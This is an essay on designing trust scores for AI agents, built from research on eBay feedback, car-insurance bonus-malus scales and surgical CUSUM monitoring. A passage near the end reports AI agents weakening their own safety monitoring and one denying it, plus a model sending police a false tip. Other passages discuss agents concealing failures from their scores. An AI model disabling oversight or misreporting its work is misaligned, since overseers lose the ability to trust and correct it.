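An operator might respond to on-off attacks by setting a high trust threshold and excluding any agent with a mixed record. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, found that this can backfire. He simulated 100 radio devices that reported whether licensed frequencies were free, and a base station that combined their reports. If a device helped cause interference for a licence holder, the base station replaced every entry in that device's stored record with a failure. It ignored devices with scores below 0.65.

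When devices gave false reports 40% of the time, the base station did slightly worse with the trust rule than without it, missing more frequencies that were in use and raising more false alarms about free ones. (Yu's text gives the attack rate as 40%, but the caption of his graph of these errors gives 50%.) Under heavier on-off attacks, the trust rule greatly reduced the losses.

Many mediocre reports can be more accurate together than a few. If 100 devices are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If the gate leaves only five devices of the same quality, that falls to 68%. Yu concluded that the problem arises only when the share of honest reports is close to the gate. Having more reports also stops helping if the attackers coordinate, because they can all lie at once.

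Before excluding an agent, an operator should therefore ask whether its work is still useful when combined with other agents' work. A fraudulent refund harms the shop even if 99 other agents issue theirs correctly, so the shop has good reason to suspend a dishonest refund agent. But if several agents check the same invoice, an agent that is right 60% of the time may still improve the combined result.

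Exclusion also gives the remaining agents more work. Yu pointed out that most trust models assume trusted agents can handle any number of requests. When capacity is limited, customers overload the few agents with the best scores, the work arrives late, and those agents receive poor ratings for delays that the customers caused. If the shop suspended five of its ten refund agents, the other five would have twice as many refunds to issue, and the backlog might cause some of their scores to fall below the gate.

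Kang and Wu reduced these problems by using two thresholds. In their simulation, a viewer's computer always accepted chunks from senders that scored at least 0.9, never accepted them from senders below 0.5, and accepted them half the time from the rest. Viewers received data faster than with a single threshold of 0.8, and the advantage grew as network conditions got worse and honest senders made more mistakes. Senders in the middle group also still supplied enough chunks to produce new evidence about their conduct, so honest ones could regain full trust.

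## eBay sellers: what people do when they know the rule

Most of the attackers in those experiments followed a schedule that researchers had set. Sellers on eBay know how the trust rule works and choose for themselves when to take care and when to cheat. After a sale, the buyer can leave a positive, neutral or negative rating. As Post, Shah and Mislove explain in *Bazaar*, a seller's feedback score is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones.

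By this formula, the asymmetry ratio is only 1. But each buyer can also read the individual ratings and decide whether to trust the seller and how much to bid, so buyers in effect set both the gate and the penalty. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two studies in which negative comments lowered selling prices for some kinds of product, while positive comments had no clear effect.

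### After the first negative rating

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time. They had no direct record of past sales, so they estimated sales growth from the dated ratings in each seller's history. A typical seller's weekly sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 122 after four weeks of growth, or 72 after four weeks of decline.

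A seller's later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and hurt sales much less. If the first came after 100 sales, the next would come after about 80 more. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

One explanation is that sellers take less care once their record is no longer perfect, because another negative rating now harms them less. The change in conduct could be tiny. If sellers get negative ratings on 1% of sales when they take care and 99% when they cheat, cheating on one sale in 400 is enough to raise their rate of negative ratings by about a quarter. Cabral and Hortaçsu also considered whether sellers had instead become less able to give good service.

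Buyers may have changed instead. Someone whose parcel arrives late might blame the post office if the seller has a perfect record, but blame the seller if another buyer has already complained. If the share of unhappy buyers who complain rose from 50% to 62.5%, negative ratings would arrive 25% faster even if the service stayed the same.

Bad luck is hard to rule out. If a seller's accidents are independent, its wait for a second negative rating is no shorter, on average, than its wait for the first. But careless sellers collect most of the later negative ratings, so a study that pooled all sellers' waits would find shorter ones after the first rating even if nobody's conduct had changed. Some bad luck also persists, such as an unreliable courier. Luck alone could also make negative ratings more frequent just before sellers leave. For example, if a seller has an accident on 1% of sales and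 quits after two negative ratings within 50 sales, its last 50 sales have a failure rate of at least 4%, even though it was as careful as ever.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) avoided some of these problems with a controlled experiment, selling matching items under different eBay identities. The established identity's prices were higher by 7.6% of the selling price. New identities with one or two negative ratings got prices as high as those with none. Prices and sales growth are different measures, but it seems plausible that a bad rating hurts less when the seller has little reputation to lose.

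### Why a good reputation wears out

Suppose buyers think a seller is either committed to honesty or an opportunist who cheats when it is profitable. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that an opportunist can't keep a reputation for honesty forever if buyers see only noisy results, because in the long run buyers will almost surely learn that the seller is an opportunist.

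The result needs several conditions:

- any rating can follow any conduct, so a single bad rating proves nothing
- with enough ratings, buyers could work out any fixed pattern of conduct from the frequencies
- the seller's type never changes
- buyers have a single best response to an honest seller, and honesty would not be in the opportunist's interest if there were only one sale

Suppose honest sellers get a negative rating on 1% of sales and dishonest sellers get one on 10%. If buyers think there is a 50% chance that a seller is honest, one negative rating lowers this to 9%. If they are already 99.9% sure, one negative rating lowers their confidence only to 99.0%. A seller with an excellent reputation can therefore cheat now and then with almost no damage to it. But each act of cheating slightly raises the seller's rate of negative ratings, so over a long enough record buyers notice and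 the reputation wears out.

When buyers observe a seller's conduct imperfectly, an opportunist will not stay honest forever to protect its reputation. If buyers expected it to, they would learn nothing about its type from its ratings, so a bad rating would do it no harm and it would have no reason to stay honest. With perfect observation, the first act of cheating would reveal the seller's type, and fear of that can keep it honest forever.

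The theorem doesn't establish how long a reputation lasts. Cripps and colleagues point out that an opportunist who is patient enough can still expect to earn nearly as much over the whole game as if it could commit to honesty. They also suggest that permanent reputations need a source of new uncertainty, such as changes in sellers' types.

An operator can create some of that doubt with a forgetting factor, which gives older evidence less weight. If this kept buyers from ever being more than 99% sure, the same negative rating would lower their belief to 91% instead of 99.0%.

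### Giving up at the bottom

In *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013), sellers' types do change, and their own effort helps determine how. A seller's product is either good or bad until a random event makes its quality obsolete. The new quality is good if the seller is investing at that moment. Buyers see neither the quality nor the investment, and the price they pay depends on the seller's reputation, which is the probability they assign to the product being good.

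If buyers learn only from good news that a bad product could never produce, such as a successful drug trial, one success takes the firm's reputation to the maximum. A firm with a low reputation gains the most from a success, so firms work hard while their reputation is low and make less effort once it is high.

If buyers learn only from bad news that a good product would never cause, such as an exploding battery, one such event takes a firm's reputation to zero. A firm near the top has the most to lose, so it keeps investing, but below some cutoff it stops. Buyers expect this, so they give a firm below the cutoff little credit for a spell without accidents. If quality becomes obsolete at least as often as bad products break down, that firm's reputation keeps falling and never recovers. The firm chooses this lockout, because recovery is no longer worth the investment.

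The cutoff depends partly on what buyers expect. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found a range of possible cutoffs in the bad-news case, each of which holds if buyers expect it. An operator that assumes every agent below 40 points is hopeless could therefore make owners give up at 40.

An operator with a slow-up, fast-down rule reacts mostly to failures, so its situation is close to the bad-news case. Suppose the refund shop lets suspended agents earn points on supervised refunds. Each refund costs the agent's owner $1 to prepare carefully, and regaining the permission is worth $50. An agent with a 5% failure rate gains half a point per refund on average, so reaching the gate at 50 takes about 20 refunds and $20 from a score of 40, or about 60 refunds and $60 from a score of 20. The owner will pay for the recovery from 40. At 20 the owner won't, and might switch the agent to a cheaper, less reliable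 model instead. A larger penalty makes this more likely, because it lowers the agent's score further and slows its recovery.

The trap is easier to escape if good agents can produce good news. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also studied signals that both good and bad firms can produce. If investment is cheap enough, firms with the worst reputations keep investing as long as their reputation can still rise while buyers expect no effort. The shop could give a suspended agent difficult test refunds that careless agents usually get wrong. Passing them would raise the shop's opinion of the agent much more than another routine refund would.

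Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn consider Cabral and Hortaçsu's results consistent with the bad-news case. In *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (2013), they add that a firm stops investing as its reputation nears the level at which it would exit the market, because it won't be around to benefit. That would explain the extra complaints before sellers leave eBay, but sellers leaving because of bad luck would explain them too.

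### How much history to publish

It seems natural that buyers would be safer with longer records. Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, showed that this isn't always true. In his model, every seller is able to give good service but can save money by not bothering, and each buyer trades only once. The website publishes how many of a seller's last N ratings were negative. (To keep the mathematics simple, each new rating replaces a random old one.)

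Let c be what a seller saves by cheating, α the chance of a negative rating when it takes care, and β the chance when it cheats. As with the suspensions in the section on repeated games, a negative rating deters cheating only if it costs the seller at least

c / (β − α)

in future income, and a careful seller then loses an average of

αc / (β − α)

per sale. N doesn't appear in either formula. If c is $10, α is 1% and β is 99%, a negative rating has to cost the seller about $10.20. When buyers see only the latest rating, the next buyer pays $10.20 less. When they see the last 30, each buyer pays about 34 cents less until the rating drops out, which takes 30 sales on average. The total is the same.

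Dellarocas proved that publishing a seller's full history wouldn't reduce the loss either. Radner's long batches could reduce it because the same principal employed the agent throughout and could wait for the final count. An eBay buyer who trades once has no reason to overpay now so that the seller can be judged more fairly later.

The loss depends instead on how well ratings distinguish care from cheating. The table gives calculated values for patient sellers who save $10 by cheating.

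| Quality of the ratings | Penalty needed | Careful seller's average loss per sale | Least the goods must be worth to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1%, β = 99% | $10.20 | $0.10 | $10.41 |
| The same, but 5% of buyers rate wrongly | $11.34 | $0.67 | $11.57 |
| α = 5%, β = 50% | $22.22 | $1.11 | $49.38 |

The last column matters because the seller's penalty is lost future income. If taking care adds too little to what buyers will pay, the seller doesn't have enough to lose, and no feedback system of this kind can make them careful.

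In Dellarocas's best equilibrium, a seller with a perfect record always takes care, but one with negative ratings sometimes cheats. The penalty is that buyers expect this and bid less. If N is 30 and goods are worth twice the cost of care, a seller with one negative rating would cheat on just under 2% of sales, and its chance of another negative rating would rise from 1% to about 2.7%. So this theory also predicts that a second negative rating comes sooner than the first, as Cabral and Hortaçsu found, and we can't tell from their data which theory is right.

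Among the 36,233 eBay sales from 1999 that Resnick and Zeckhauser studied, fewer than 1% of buyers' ratings were negative or neutral. Dellarocas used the model to argue that we should expect complaints to be rare if the system works. But *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser's paper, also found that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other tended to match. Some unhappy buyers may have kept quiet for fear that the seller would retaliate.

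Only about one in three buyers leaves feedback, according to eBay, as quoted in Value Added Resource's *New eBay Seller Protections Coming Soon*. Dellarocas recommended counting a buyer's silence as a positive rating, and eBay began to do something similar in Britain in April 2025. Sellers in Australia have received automatic positive ratings since March 2026 if the order arrived on time with tracking and the buyer reported no problem, according to eBay's *Feedback policy*.

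If only a third of unhappy buyers complain, each complaint has to cost the seller three times as much. Careful sellers also receive a third as many unfair complaints, so their average loss stays the same. However, the goods in the first row of the table would have to be worth at least $31. An operator who counts unaudited actions as successes also needs to set the gate higher, because an agent that fails on 6% of its actions will have a recorded failure rate of only 2% if the auditor checks a third of them.

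The case for short records also depends on every seller being equally capable. Buyers need more evidence when they have to find out which sellers are competent. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) estimates that eBay buyers can identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy after 25 transactions, even though ratings are biased. AI agents often fail because they lack ability, so one recent result is rarely enough to judge them.

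### Many small sales and one large fraud

Post and colleagues found an eBay seller that had made more money from two fraudulent sales than from hundreds of honest ones. Suppose a seller sells 300 postcards for $5 each, at a profit of 50 cents each, then takes payment for two $900 laptops and never sends them. It has earned $150 honestly and $1,800 by fraud, and its score is 298, with 99.3% positive ratings.

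No single penalty fits both kinds of sale, whatever the asymmetry ratio. To deter a $900 fraud when α is 1% and β is 99%, a negative rating has to cost the seller $918. A careful postcard seller, who has an accident on 1% of sales, would then lose an average of $9.18 per sale, more than the price of the card. A penalty of $5.10 would deter cheating on postcards, but a laptop seller could then gain $900 by fraud and lose only $5.10.

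The small sales don't have to be real. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007) describes research by John Morgan and Jennifer Brown on an active market in which eBay users bought compliments to raise their scores. Post and colleagues later counted 350 auctions for positive feedback, priced between 1 and 99 cents.

Their own system, Bazaar, limits how much a seller can take at once. It links two users by the total value of their successful trades, so sales of $5 and $10 create a link worth $15. Before a new sale, it adds up how much value can flow from the buyer to the seller through chains of these links, and flags the sale if the price is higher. It also sets aside the value of each sale until the buyer reports the outcome, because some sellers take payment for many items before the first complaint arrives. Fake sales between a cheat's own accounts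 don't help, because they add no links to honest buyers.

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of records of more than 8 million auctions in five categories of eBay's British site. It would have flagged auctions worth over £164,000 that later received negative feedback.

A seller in this system can steal no more than the value of its honest trade. The postcard seller has $1,500 of honest sales, so it could take payment for one laptop before the software flagged the second. That fraud would still bring in $900, six times its honest profit. To make it unprofitable, the marketplace also has to make the seller lose something worth more than that.

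### The price of a new name

When new accounts are free, sellers can escape even a heavy penalty by whitewashing, which means abandoning a penalized account and opening a new one. Post and colleagues mention one eBay user who created 260 accounts and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people.

Friedman and Resnick studied the problem in a game where strangers meet at random and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, neither earns anything. Everyone can look up the record attached to any name. After each round, some players leave and new ones arrive.

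When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who has cheated and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. But if changing names is free, a player can cheat every round, return each time as a newcomer, and earn 2 points a round.

In Friedman and Resnick's solution, established players defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway to earn a good reputation. An established player that cheats another one gains 1 point. If it then returns under a new name and meets an established player, it loses 1 point instead of earning 1, which leaves it 2 points worse off in that round. Cheating therefore gains nothing on average as long as the player has at least an even chance of still being in the game next round.

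These dues fall on honest newcomers too, which seems wasteful. In theory, everyone could trust newcomers under a community-wide grim trigger, where a single defection ends cooperation permanently, but one mistake or one malicious player would set it off. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes and names are free, no equilibrium in a large population can do much better than imposing dues on newcomers. Free names therefore lead to distrust of newcomers, even if nearly all of them are honest.

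eBay buyers seem to penalize new sellers. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, new identities got lower prices than the established one. A new identity with no complaints did no better than one with a complaint or two, so a newcomer with a bad rating would not have gotten higher prices by changing its name.

Dellarocas reached a similar conclusion and calculated the cost. To make whitewashing pointless, a site has to start every newcomer at the worst score, with all published ratings negative. If each negative rating carries a penalty of $10.20, a newcomer gives up about $10 when the site publishes one rating and about $306 when it publishes 30. Short records therefore have an advantage where names are free, provided buyers don't need long ones to judge ability.

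Software agents make the problem worse. If new agents start above the gate, an owner whose agent has fallen below it can register a copy in seconds instead of earning the points back. DynaTrust provides fully trusted replacements, so the owner doesn't even need to register a copy. Microsoft's cap on the scores of helper agents makes copying less useful.

An owner can also copy a good reputation. Suppose an agent has earned the right to issue $500 refunds, and its owner starts 100 copies that inherit its score. If each copy makes one fraudulent refund before the first audit, the shop loses $50,000, although no copy has more than one failure on its record. The shop can prevent this by setting one limit on the total unaudited refunds from all of an owner's agents.

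Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives to distrusting newcomers until they prove themselves. One is an entry fee, which lets others trust newcomers at once but shuts out people who can't afford it. The other is an identifier that each person can get only once. A certificate provider checks who the person is and issues one name for each community, and encryption keeps that name separate from the person's real identity. For software agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, since a program can be copied any number of times.

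A refundable deposit could work like an entry fee for agents, and the limit on unaudited refunds determines how large it must be. If a new owner's agents can together have at most $200 of unaudited refunds, a $200 deposit covers everything they could steal before the first audit. The shop can then let honest newcomers start work immediately and raise the limit as their audited refunds add up.

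## Car insurance scales: step sizes, claim rates and hidden accidents

Car insurers face the same problem as eBay's buyers, but they write down their trust rule and set a price for each step. Most insurers in Europe and Asia use a bonus-malus system, which puts each driver in a class that determines the premium. A claim-free year moves the driver down one class, to a lower premium, and an at-fault accident moves them up several. This is a fixed-step rule with one update a year. It has no gate, because a driver with a bad record pays more but keeps driving, so the insurer keeps collecting evidence.

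Belgium had one compulsory scale from 1971 and replaced it in 1992. *Bonus-Malus Systems* (Lemaire, 1998) and *A Comparative Analysis of 30 Bonus-Malus Systems* (Lemaire and Zi, 1994) give both scales in full. Premium levels are percentages of a base premium.

| | 1971 scale | 1992 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 18 | 23 |
| Premium levels, from best class to worst | from 60 to 120 in steps of 5, with two classes at 100, then 130, 140, 160 and 200 | three classes at 54, then steps of 3 up to 69, of 4 up to 85, of 5 up to 105 and of 6 up to 123, then 130, 140, 160 and 200 |
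| New private driver starts at | 85 | 85 |
| Claim-free year | down 1 class | down 1 class |
| First claim in a year | up 2 | up 4 |
| Each further claim that year | up 3 | up 5 |

Under both scales, four claim-free years in a row bring any driver back to level 100 or below. The three best classes of the 1992 scale all cost 54, which protects the best drivers from a single unlucky accident. A driver in the very best class who has one accident pays 60 the next year, 57 the year after and then 54 again.

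Drivers can't escape a bad class by changing insurers, because the new company asks for a certificate from the old one showing their class and recent claims. Nearly all countries penalise the number of claims and ignore their cost. Lemaire explains that a driver's care affects how often accidents happen much more than how expensive they are.

### A ladder with four classes

Actuaries analyse these scales as Markov chains, so a driver's next class must depend only on the present class and this year's claims. The Belgian four-year rule breaks this condition because the next class also depends on how many clean years the driver has had. Lemaire restored it by splitting some classes according to the number of clean years, which turned 23 classes into 35.

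A smaller ladder can be worked out by hand. Suppose there are four classes, with class 1 the cheapest. A clean year moves a driver down one class and a year with a claim moves them up two, as far as class 4. Let p be the chance of a claim in any year, q = 1 − p the chance of a clean one, and s₁ to s₄ the long-run shares of drivers in each class. In the long run, as many drivers enter each class as leave it:

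- Drivers leave class 1 when they have a claim and enter it from class 2 after a clean year, so ps₁ = qs₂.
- Everyone leaves class 2 each year, and only drivers from class 3 with a clean year enter it, so s₂ = qs₃.
- Drivers leave class 4 after a clean year and enter it from classes 2 and 3 after a claim, so qs₄ = p(s₂ + s₃).

If p is 10%, then s₂ is 0.111 times s₁, s₃ is 0.123 times s₁ and s₄ is 0.026 times s₁. The shares have to add up to 1, so s₁ is 1 / 1.261, or 79%.

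| Chance of a claim per year | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 9% | 10% | 2% |
| 33% | 35% | 17% | 26% | 22% |
| 50% | 14% | 14% | 29% | 43% |

An operator can use such shares to interpret an agent's position on a scale. If half of all drivers have a 10% claim rate and the other half a 50% rate, the chance that a driver has the higher rate is 15% in class 1 and 95% in class 4. *Stationary probabilities and the monotone likelihood ratio in bonus-malus systems* (Ágoston and Papp, 2025) studies the general form of this property, in which a worse class is always stronger evidence of a worse driver.

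### Why drivers crowd into the best classes

On a longer ladder, there is a shortcut for the share of time a driver spends in the best class. Let d be the number of classes a claim costs. Each year the driver climbs pd classes on average. A clean year brings the driver down one class, unless the driver is already in the best class and has nowhere to go. Over a lifetime the ups and downs have to balance, so if s is the share of time in the best class, q(1 − s) = pd and

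s = 1 − pd/q

This ignores the top of the ladder, which drivers with low claim rates seldom reach. At a claim rate of 10%, a driver spends 89% of the time in the best class if each claim moves them up one class, 78% if it moves them up two and 56% if it moves them up four. If each claim moves them up nine classes, the share falls to zero, because the break-even rate, 1 / (1 + d), is then 10%. Lemaire's full calculation also gives 89% for Brazil's scale, where a claim moves the driver up one class.

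The old Belgian penalty of two classes breaks even at one claim every three years, and Lemaire and Zi describe the scale as designed for that rate. But after the oil shock of 1974, the average fell to about one claim every ten years. In *Construction of the New Belgian Motor Third Party Tariff Structure* (1988), Lemaire reported that over 61% of policyholders had the maximum discount and fewer than 0.7% paid a surcharge. One large insurer gave 793 million francs in discounts in 1985 and collected 2.3 million in surcharges. *Comments for Specific Countries. Rate of Convergence* (1995) reports that the three cheapest classes held over 80% of drivers by 1992, up from 77% in the 1988 paper.

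An insurer can make up the lost income by raising the base premium, but the government had refused to allow a large enough increase. Even where an increase is allowed, it removes most of the discount, which partly defeats the purpose of the scale. It also makes newcomers pay more. In all 30 systems that Lemaire and Zi compared, new drivers pay more than the long-run average, from 27% more in Portugal to 213% more in Germany. These extra charges resemble the dues Friedman and Resnick found for strangers who can change names freely, though here they result mostly from the crowding.

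Lemaire calculated that a balanced Belgian scale would need a penalty of eight or nine classes per claim, which he called statistically justified but commercially impossible. The 1992 reform set the penalty at four classes, so the break-even rate is one claim every five years, still twice the average claim rate.

Crowding is a bigger problem for an insurer than for someone running AI agents. The insurer needs surcharges to pay for discounts, so it wants drivers spread over the whole scale. The refund shop has no such budget to balance, so it can let all its honest agents reach 100. It then can't tell its good agents apart, but that matters only if it wants to give the best ones more freedom.

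### How strongly the premium responds

To measure how well a scale separates drivers, actuaries use a quantity that Loimaranta (1972), in *Some Asymptotic Properties of Bonus Systems*, called efficiency. If P is a driver's long-run average premium and λ the driver's claim rate, the efficiency is

(dP / P) / (dλ / λ)

or the percentage change in the premium for a 1% change in the claim rate. At an efficiency of 1, a driver with 10% more claims pays 10% more. At 0.2, the same driver pays only about 2% more, and careful drivers subsidise careless ones.

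Suppose the four classes of the small ladder cost 60, 80, 100 and 120. A driver with a claim rate of 10% pays 66.9 on average, and one with a rate of 11% pays 67.7. That is 1.2% more for 10% more claims, an efficiency of about 0.12. Around the break-even rate of one in three, the same ladder has an efficiency of about 0.33 (computed), because drivers there spend time in every class and a small change in their claim rate noticeably changes how much time they spend in each.

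The same thing happened on a real scale, Japan's old system, which imposed a two-class penalty for most claims. Its efficiency was 0.05 at a claim rate of 10% and peaked at 1.165 at a rate of 29%, close to break-even. A fixed-step rule is most sensitive to differences between agents whose failure rates are near its break-even rate. The designer should therefore set that rate between the failure rates of agents worth keeping and those of agents worth stopping. The section on surgeons derives the exact position.

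Three countries moved their scales in this direction around 1990. The figures come from Lemaire and Zi and are for a driver with a claim rate of 10%.

| Country | Penalty per claim, before | After | Efficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2 classes, then 3 | 4 classes, then 5 | 0.024 | 0.195 |
| Japan | 2 classes, or 4 with an injury | 3 classes | 0.052 | 0.232 |
| Switzerland | 3 classes | 4 classes | 0.208 | 0.449 |

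Belgium's scale became eight times as responsive, but a driver with 10% more claims still paid only about 2% more. Switzerland made its scale the toughest of the 30 systems by adding one class to the penalty. Belgian insurers now have their own scales, which are different enough that Jacques (2025), in *Comparative analysis of a posteriori ratemaking in Motor Third-Party Liability Insurance*, had to develop a framework for comparing them.

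All these figures describe the long run, which can take decades to reach on a scale updated once a year. For the 1992 Belgian scale, Lemaire's results imply that after 30 years about 21% of drivers with a 10% claim rate would still have to change class to match the long-run shares. He pointed out that no country had kept a scale unchanged for 30 years. Software agents go through 30 updates much faster, but they may still not reach the long run if the operator changes the rule every few months or replaces the model behind the agent.

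### Paying to keep a clean record

Drivers leave some small accidents unreported, which the designers of these scales didn't want, because paying for the repair can be cheaper than losing the discount. Actuaries call this "hunger for bonus" or "bonus hunger". Some regulators openly accept it. German insurers had to tell drivers with claims of up to 1,000 marks that they could repay the money and avoid the penalty.

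Lemaire, who had set out the drivers' problem earlier in *La soif du bonus*, calculates a limit for each class below which silence pays. The difficulty is that the limit depends on future premiums, while future premiums depend on which accidents the driver will report. His method alternates between the two until neither changes:

1. Choose a limit for each class, and calculate the driver's expected future payments from every class, counting later payments for less.
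2. Compare the future payments after reporting an accident with those after keeping quiet. The difference is the new limit. Return to the first step with it.

This example uses the same four-class ladder, with premiums of $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200. Each year, a driver in class 1 has a 10% chance of having one accident and no chance of having more. Half of all accidents cost $400 and half cost $3,000. The driver values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

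The calculation starts with a driver who reports every accident. Expected future payments are then $6,583 from class 1 and $7,230 from class 3. An accident reported today puts the driver in class 3 next year instead of class 1, which costs 0.9 × ($7,230 − $6,583), or about $583. The driver should therefore pay privately for accidents below this limit, including the $400 ones. A driver who does this reports only half as many claims and expects to climb back faster after each one. Repeating the calculation with a 5% rate of reported claims lowers the limit to $554. The limits in the other three classes also stay between $400 and $3,000, so the driver's choices don't change again and the method stops.

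This driver's reported claim rate is now 5%, half the true rate. If the insurer raises the penalty from two classes to three, the limit in class 1 rises from $554 to $979. The driver then also stops reporting the occasional $800 accident. The insurer sees fewer claims, although the driver has as many accidents as before.

On the real scales, Lemaire and Zi's average limit rose from 37% to 87% of the average premium with the Belgian reform, from 21% to 81% in Japan and from 109% to 186% in Switzerland. The limit also varies widely within a scale. In Belgium it was 38% of the average premium in the best class and 285% at level 100. A driver at level 100 who reported an accident would face years of surcharges.

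We can't observe directly how many accidents drivers hide. Lemaire calculated in 1988 that if all Belgian drivers followed their limits, a true accident rate of 14.4% would produce the 10% claim rate that insurers saw, with about three accidents in ten unreported. Under the stricter rules he was recommending, with a penalty of three classes for a first claim, the same calculation put the claim rate at 7.7%, with almost half of accidents hidden. Lemaire doubted that the drop would be that large, since most drivers can't work out their limit and many couldn't afford to pay up to it. He expected the claim rate to fall by little more than one percentage point, partly perhaps because people would drive more carefully. An insurer that saw only the number of claims couldn't have told whether drivers were having fewer accidents or hiding more of them.

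*To report or not to report* (2026) uses the same basic model of drivers, who report a claim only if it exceeds a barrier.

### Making honesty cheaper

Some scales give drivers more reason to hide accidents than they need to. Taiwan's scale ranked first of the 30 for the size of accident worth hiding but sixteenth for efficiency. One claim took a driver from the lowest premium level, 50, to 110, and one clean year then brought the level down to 80. A large penalty that soon disappears gives drivers a strong reason to avoid each report, but their premium level then holds little information about them. Belgium's new scale was more efficient and ranked seventeenth for the size of accident worth hiding. Across all 30 systems, though, the two measures usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.69.

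One remedy is to penalise small accidents less. *Bonus–malus systems with different claim types and varying deductibles* (2017) proposes separate steps for small and large claims, and a deductible, the part of each loss that the driver pays. Drivers then have less reason to conceal a scratched bumper. Those who leave the company after a claim still pay the deductible, so it also discourages whitewashing.

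Another is to penalise concealment itself. Lemaire's study group proposed adding three classes to the penalty when a driver fled the scene, which would have doubled the first-claim penalty from three classes to six. The Belgian authorities refused because they thought this was a matter for the courts. Counting classes alone, a driver would still have gained by fleeing if the chance of being caught was below one half.

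The shop can do the same sum. Suppose a refund agent loses 9 points when it reports its own mistake, and audits find a quarter of unreported mistakes. If the shop takes off 9 points either way, an agent loses 2.25 points on average for hiding a mistake and 9 for reporting it. The penalty for a hidden mistake has to be more than 36 points for an agent to lose less by reporting. Like any deterrent, this changes the behavior only of agents, or owners, that choose what to report.

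### Failures that nobody reports

If the shop relied on its agents' own reports, hidden failures would let agents above the break-even failure rate gain points when they should lose them. With steps of +1 and −9, an agent that fails on 15% of refunds should lose half a point per refund. If it reports only half of its failures and the shop counts the rest as successes, its recorded failure rate is 7.5%, and it gains a quarter of a point per refund. A higher penalty wouldn't help much if it made the agent report less.

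AI agents sometimes give false accounts of their work. OpenAI said in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Other failures stay hidden because nobody looks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on July 18, 2026, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic did not tell the police until October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the cases of this kind it had identified so far had done minimal harm. A trust score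 based on reports would have missed both companies' failures while they went undetected, though neither case is evidence that an agent concealed a failure in order to protect its trust score.

A long delay causes a second problem if old evidence fades. An agent that performs 100 actions a day will perform about 8,000 in the 81 days between July 18 and October 7. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 per action, a failure entered under its original date would have almost no effect on the score. The operator should count the failure from the day someone discovers it, or a well-hidden failure will lower the agent's score less than an obvious one.

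Actuaries needed evidence that bonus hunger couldn't distort. Lemaire estimated the true cost of accidents from Belgian claims made in 1970, before the old scale began, then checked the results against 1983 claims from taxis, which the scale didn't cover. Both sets of claims gave almost the same limits. The shop could get similar evidence by auditing a random sample of all refunds, regardless of what the agents report. If the audit finds mistakes in 4% of refunds and the agents have reported mistakes in only 1%, three quarters of the mistakes are missing from the scores.

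Some failures are also hard to hide. Drivers have to report injuries to the police and the insurer, even if their premium rises. If an insurer raised its penalties and reports of dented cars fell while reports of injuries stayed level, it would have good reason to suspect that drivers were paying for the dents themselves. An operator who raises the penalty for failures can likewise compare the mistakes that agents report with those that customers and banks report without being asked.

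## Monitoring surgeons: deriving the asymmetry from the failure rate

Since the 1990s, statisticians have used patients' deaths, which are much harder to hide than minor car damage, to look for surgeons whose results are getting worse. Their main tool is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page devised for factories in 1954. It is a slow-up, fast-down rule, but its asymmetry ratio comes from a formula.

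The chart keeps a running penalty for each surgeon, starting at zero. A death raises the penalty, a survival lowers it a little, and it never goes below zero. When the penalty reaches a control limit, the chart signals and someone investigates.

The shop's refund rule is the same chart upside down, if the penalty is defined as 100 minus the agent's score. The penalty rises by 9 after a failure and falls by 1 after a success, but can't go below zero. The agent loses its permission when the penalty reaches 51.

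### Where the weights come from

The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* defines p₁ as the smallest failure rate that the hospital would find unacceptable.

Suppose p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 5%. A bad agent is then five times as likely as a good one to fail, and a good agent is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.042, times as likely as a bad one to succeed. Multiplying by 5 for each failure and dividing by 1.042 for each success shows how much more likely a bad agent is than a good one to produce a whole record. For two failures and 50 successes, the result is 5 × 5 / 1.042⁵⁰, or about 3.2.

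Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the chart its weights:

- a failure adds ln(p₁ / p₀)
- a success subtracts ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))

The asymmetry ratio is the first weight divided by the second. The table gives calculated values for four pairs of rates.

| Acceptable rate | Unacceptable rate | Failure adds | Success subtracts | Asymmetry ratio | Break-even rate |
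|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.92 | 0.18 | 5 | 16.6% |
| 5% | 15% | 1.10 | 0.11 | 10 | 9.2% |
| 1% | 5% | 1.61 | 0.041 | 39 | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.61 | 0.0040 | 401 | 0.25% |

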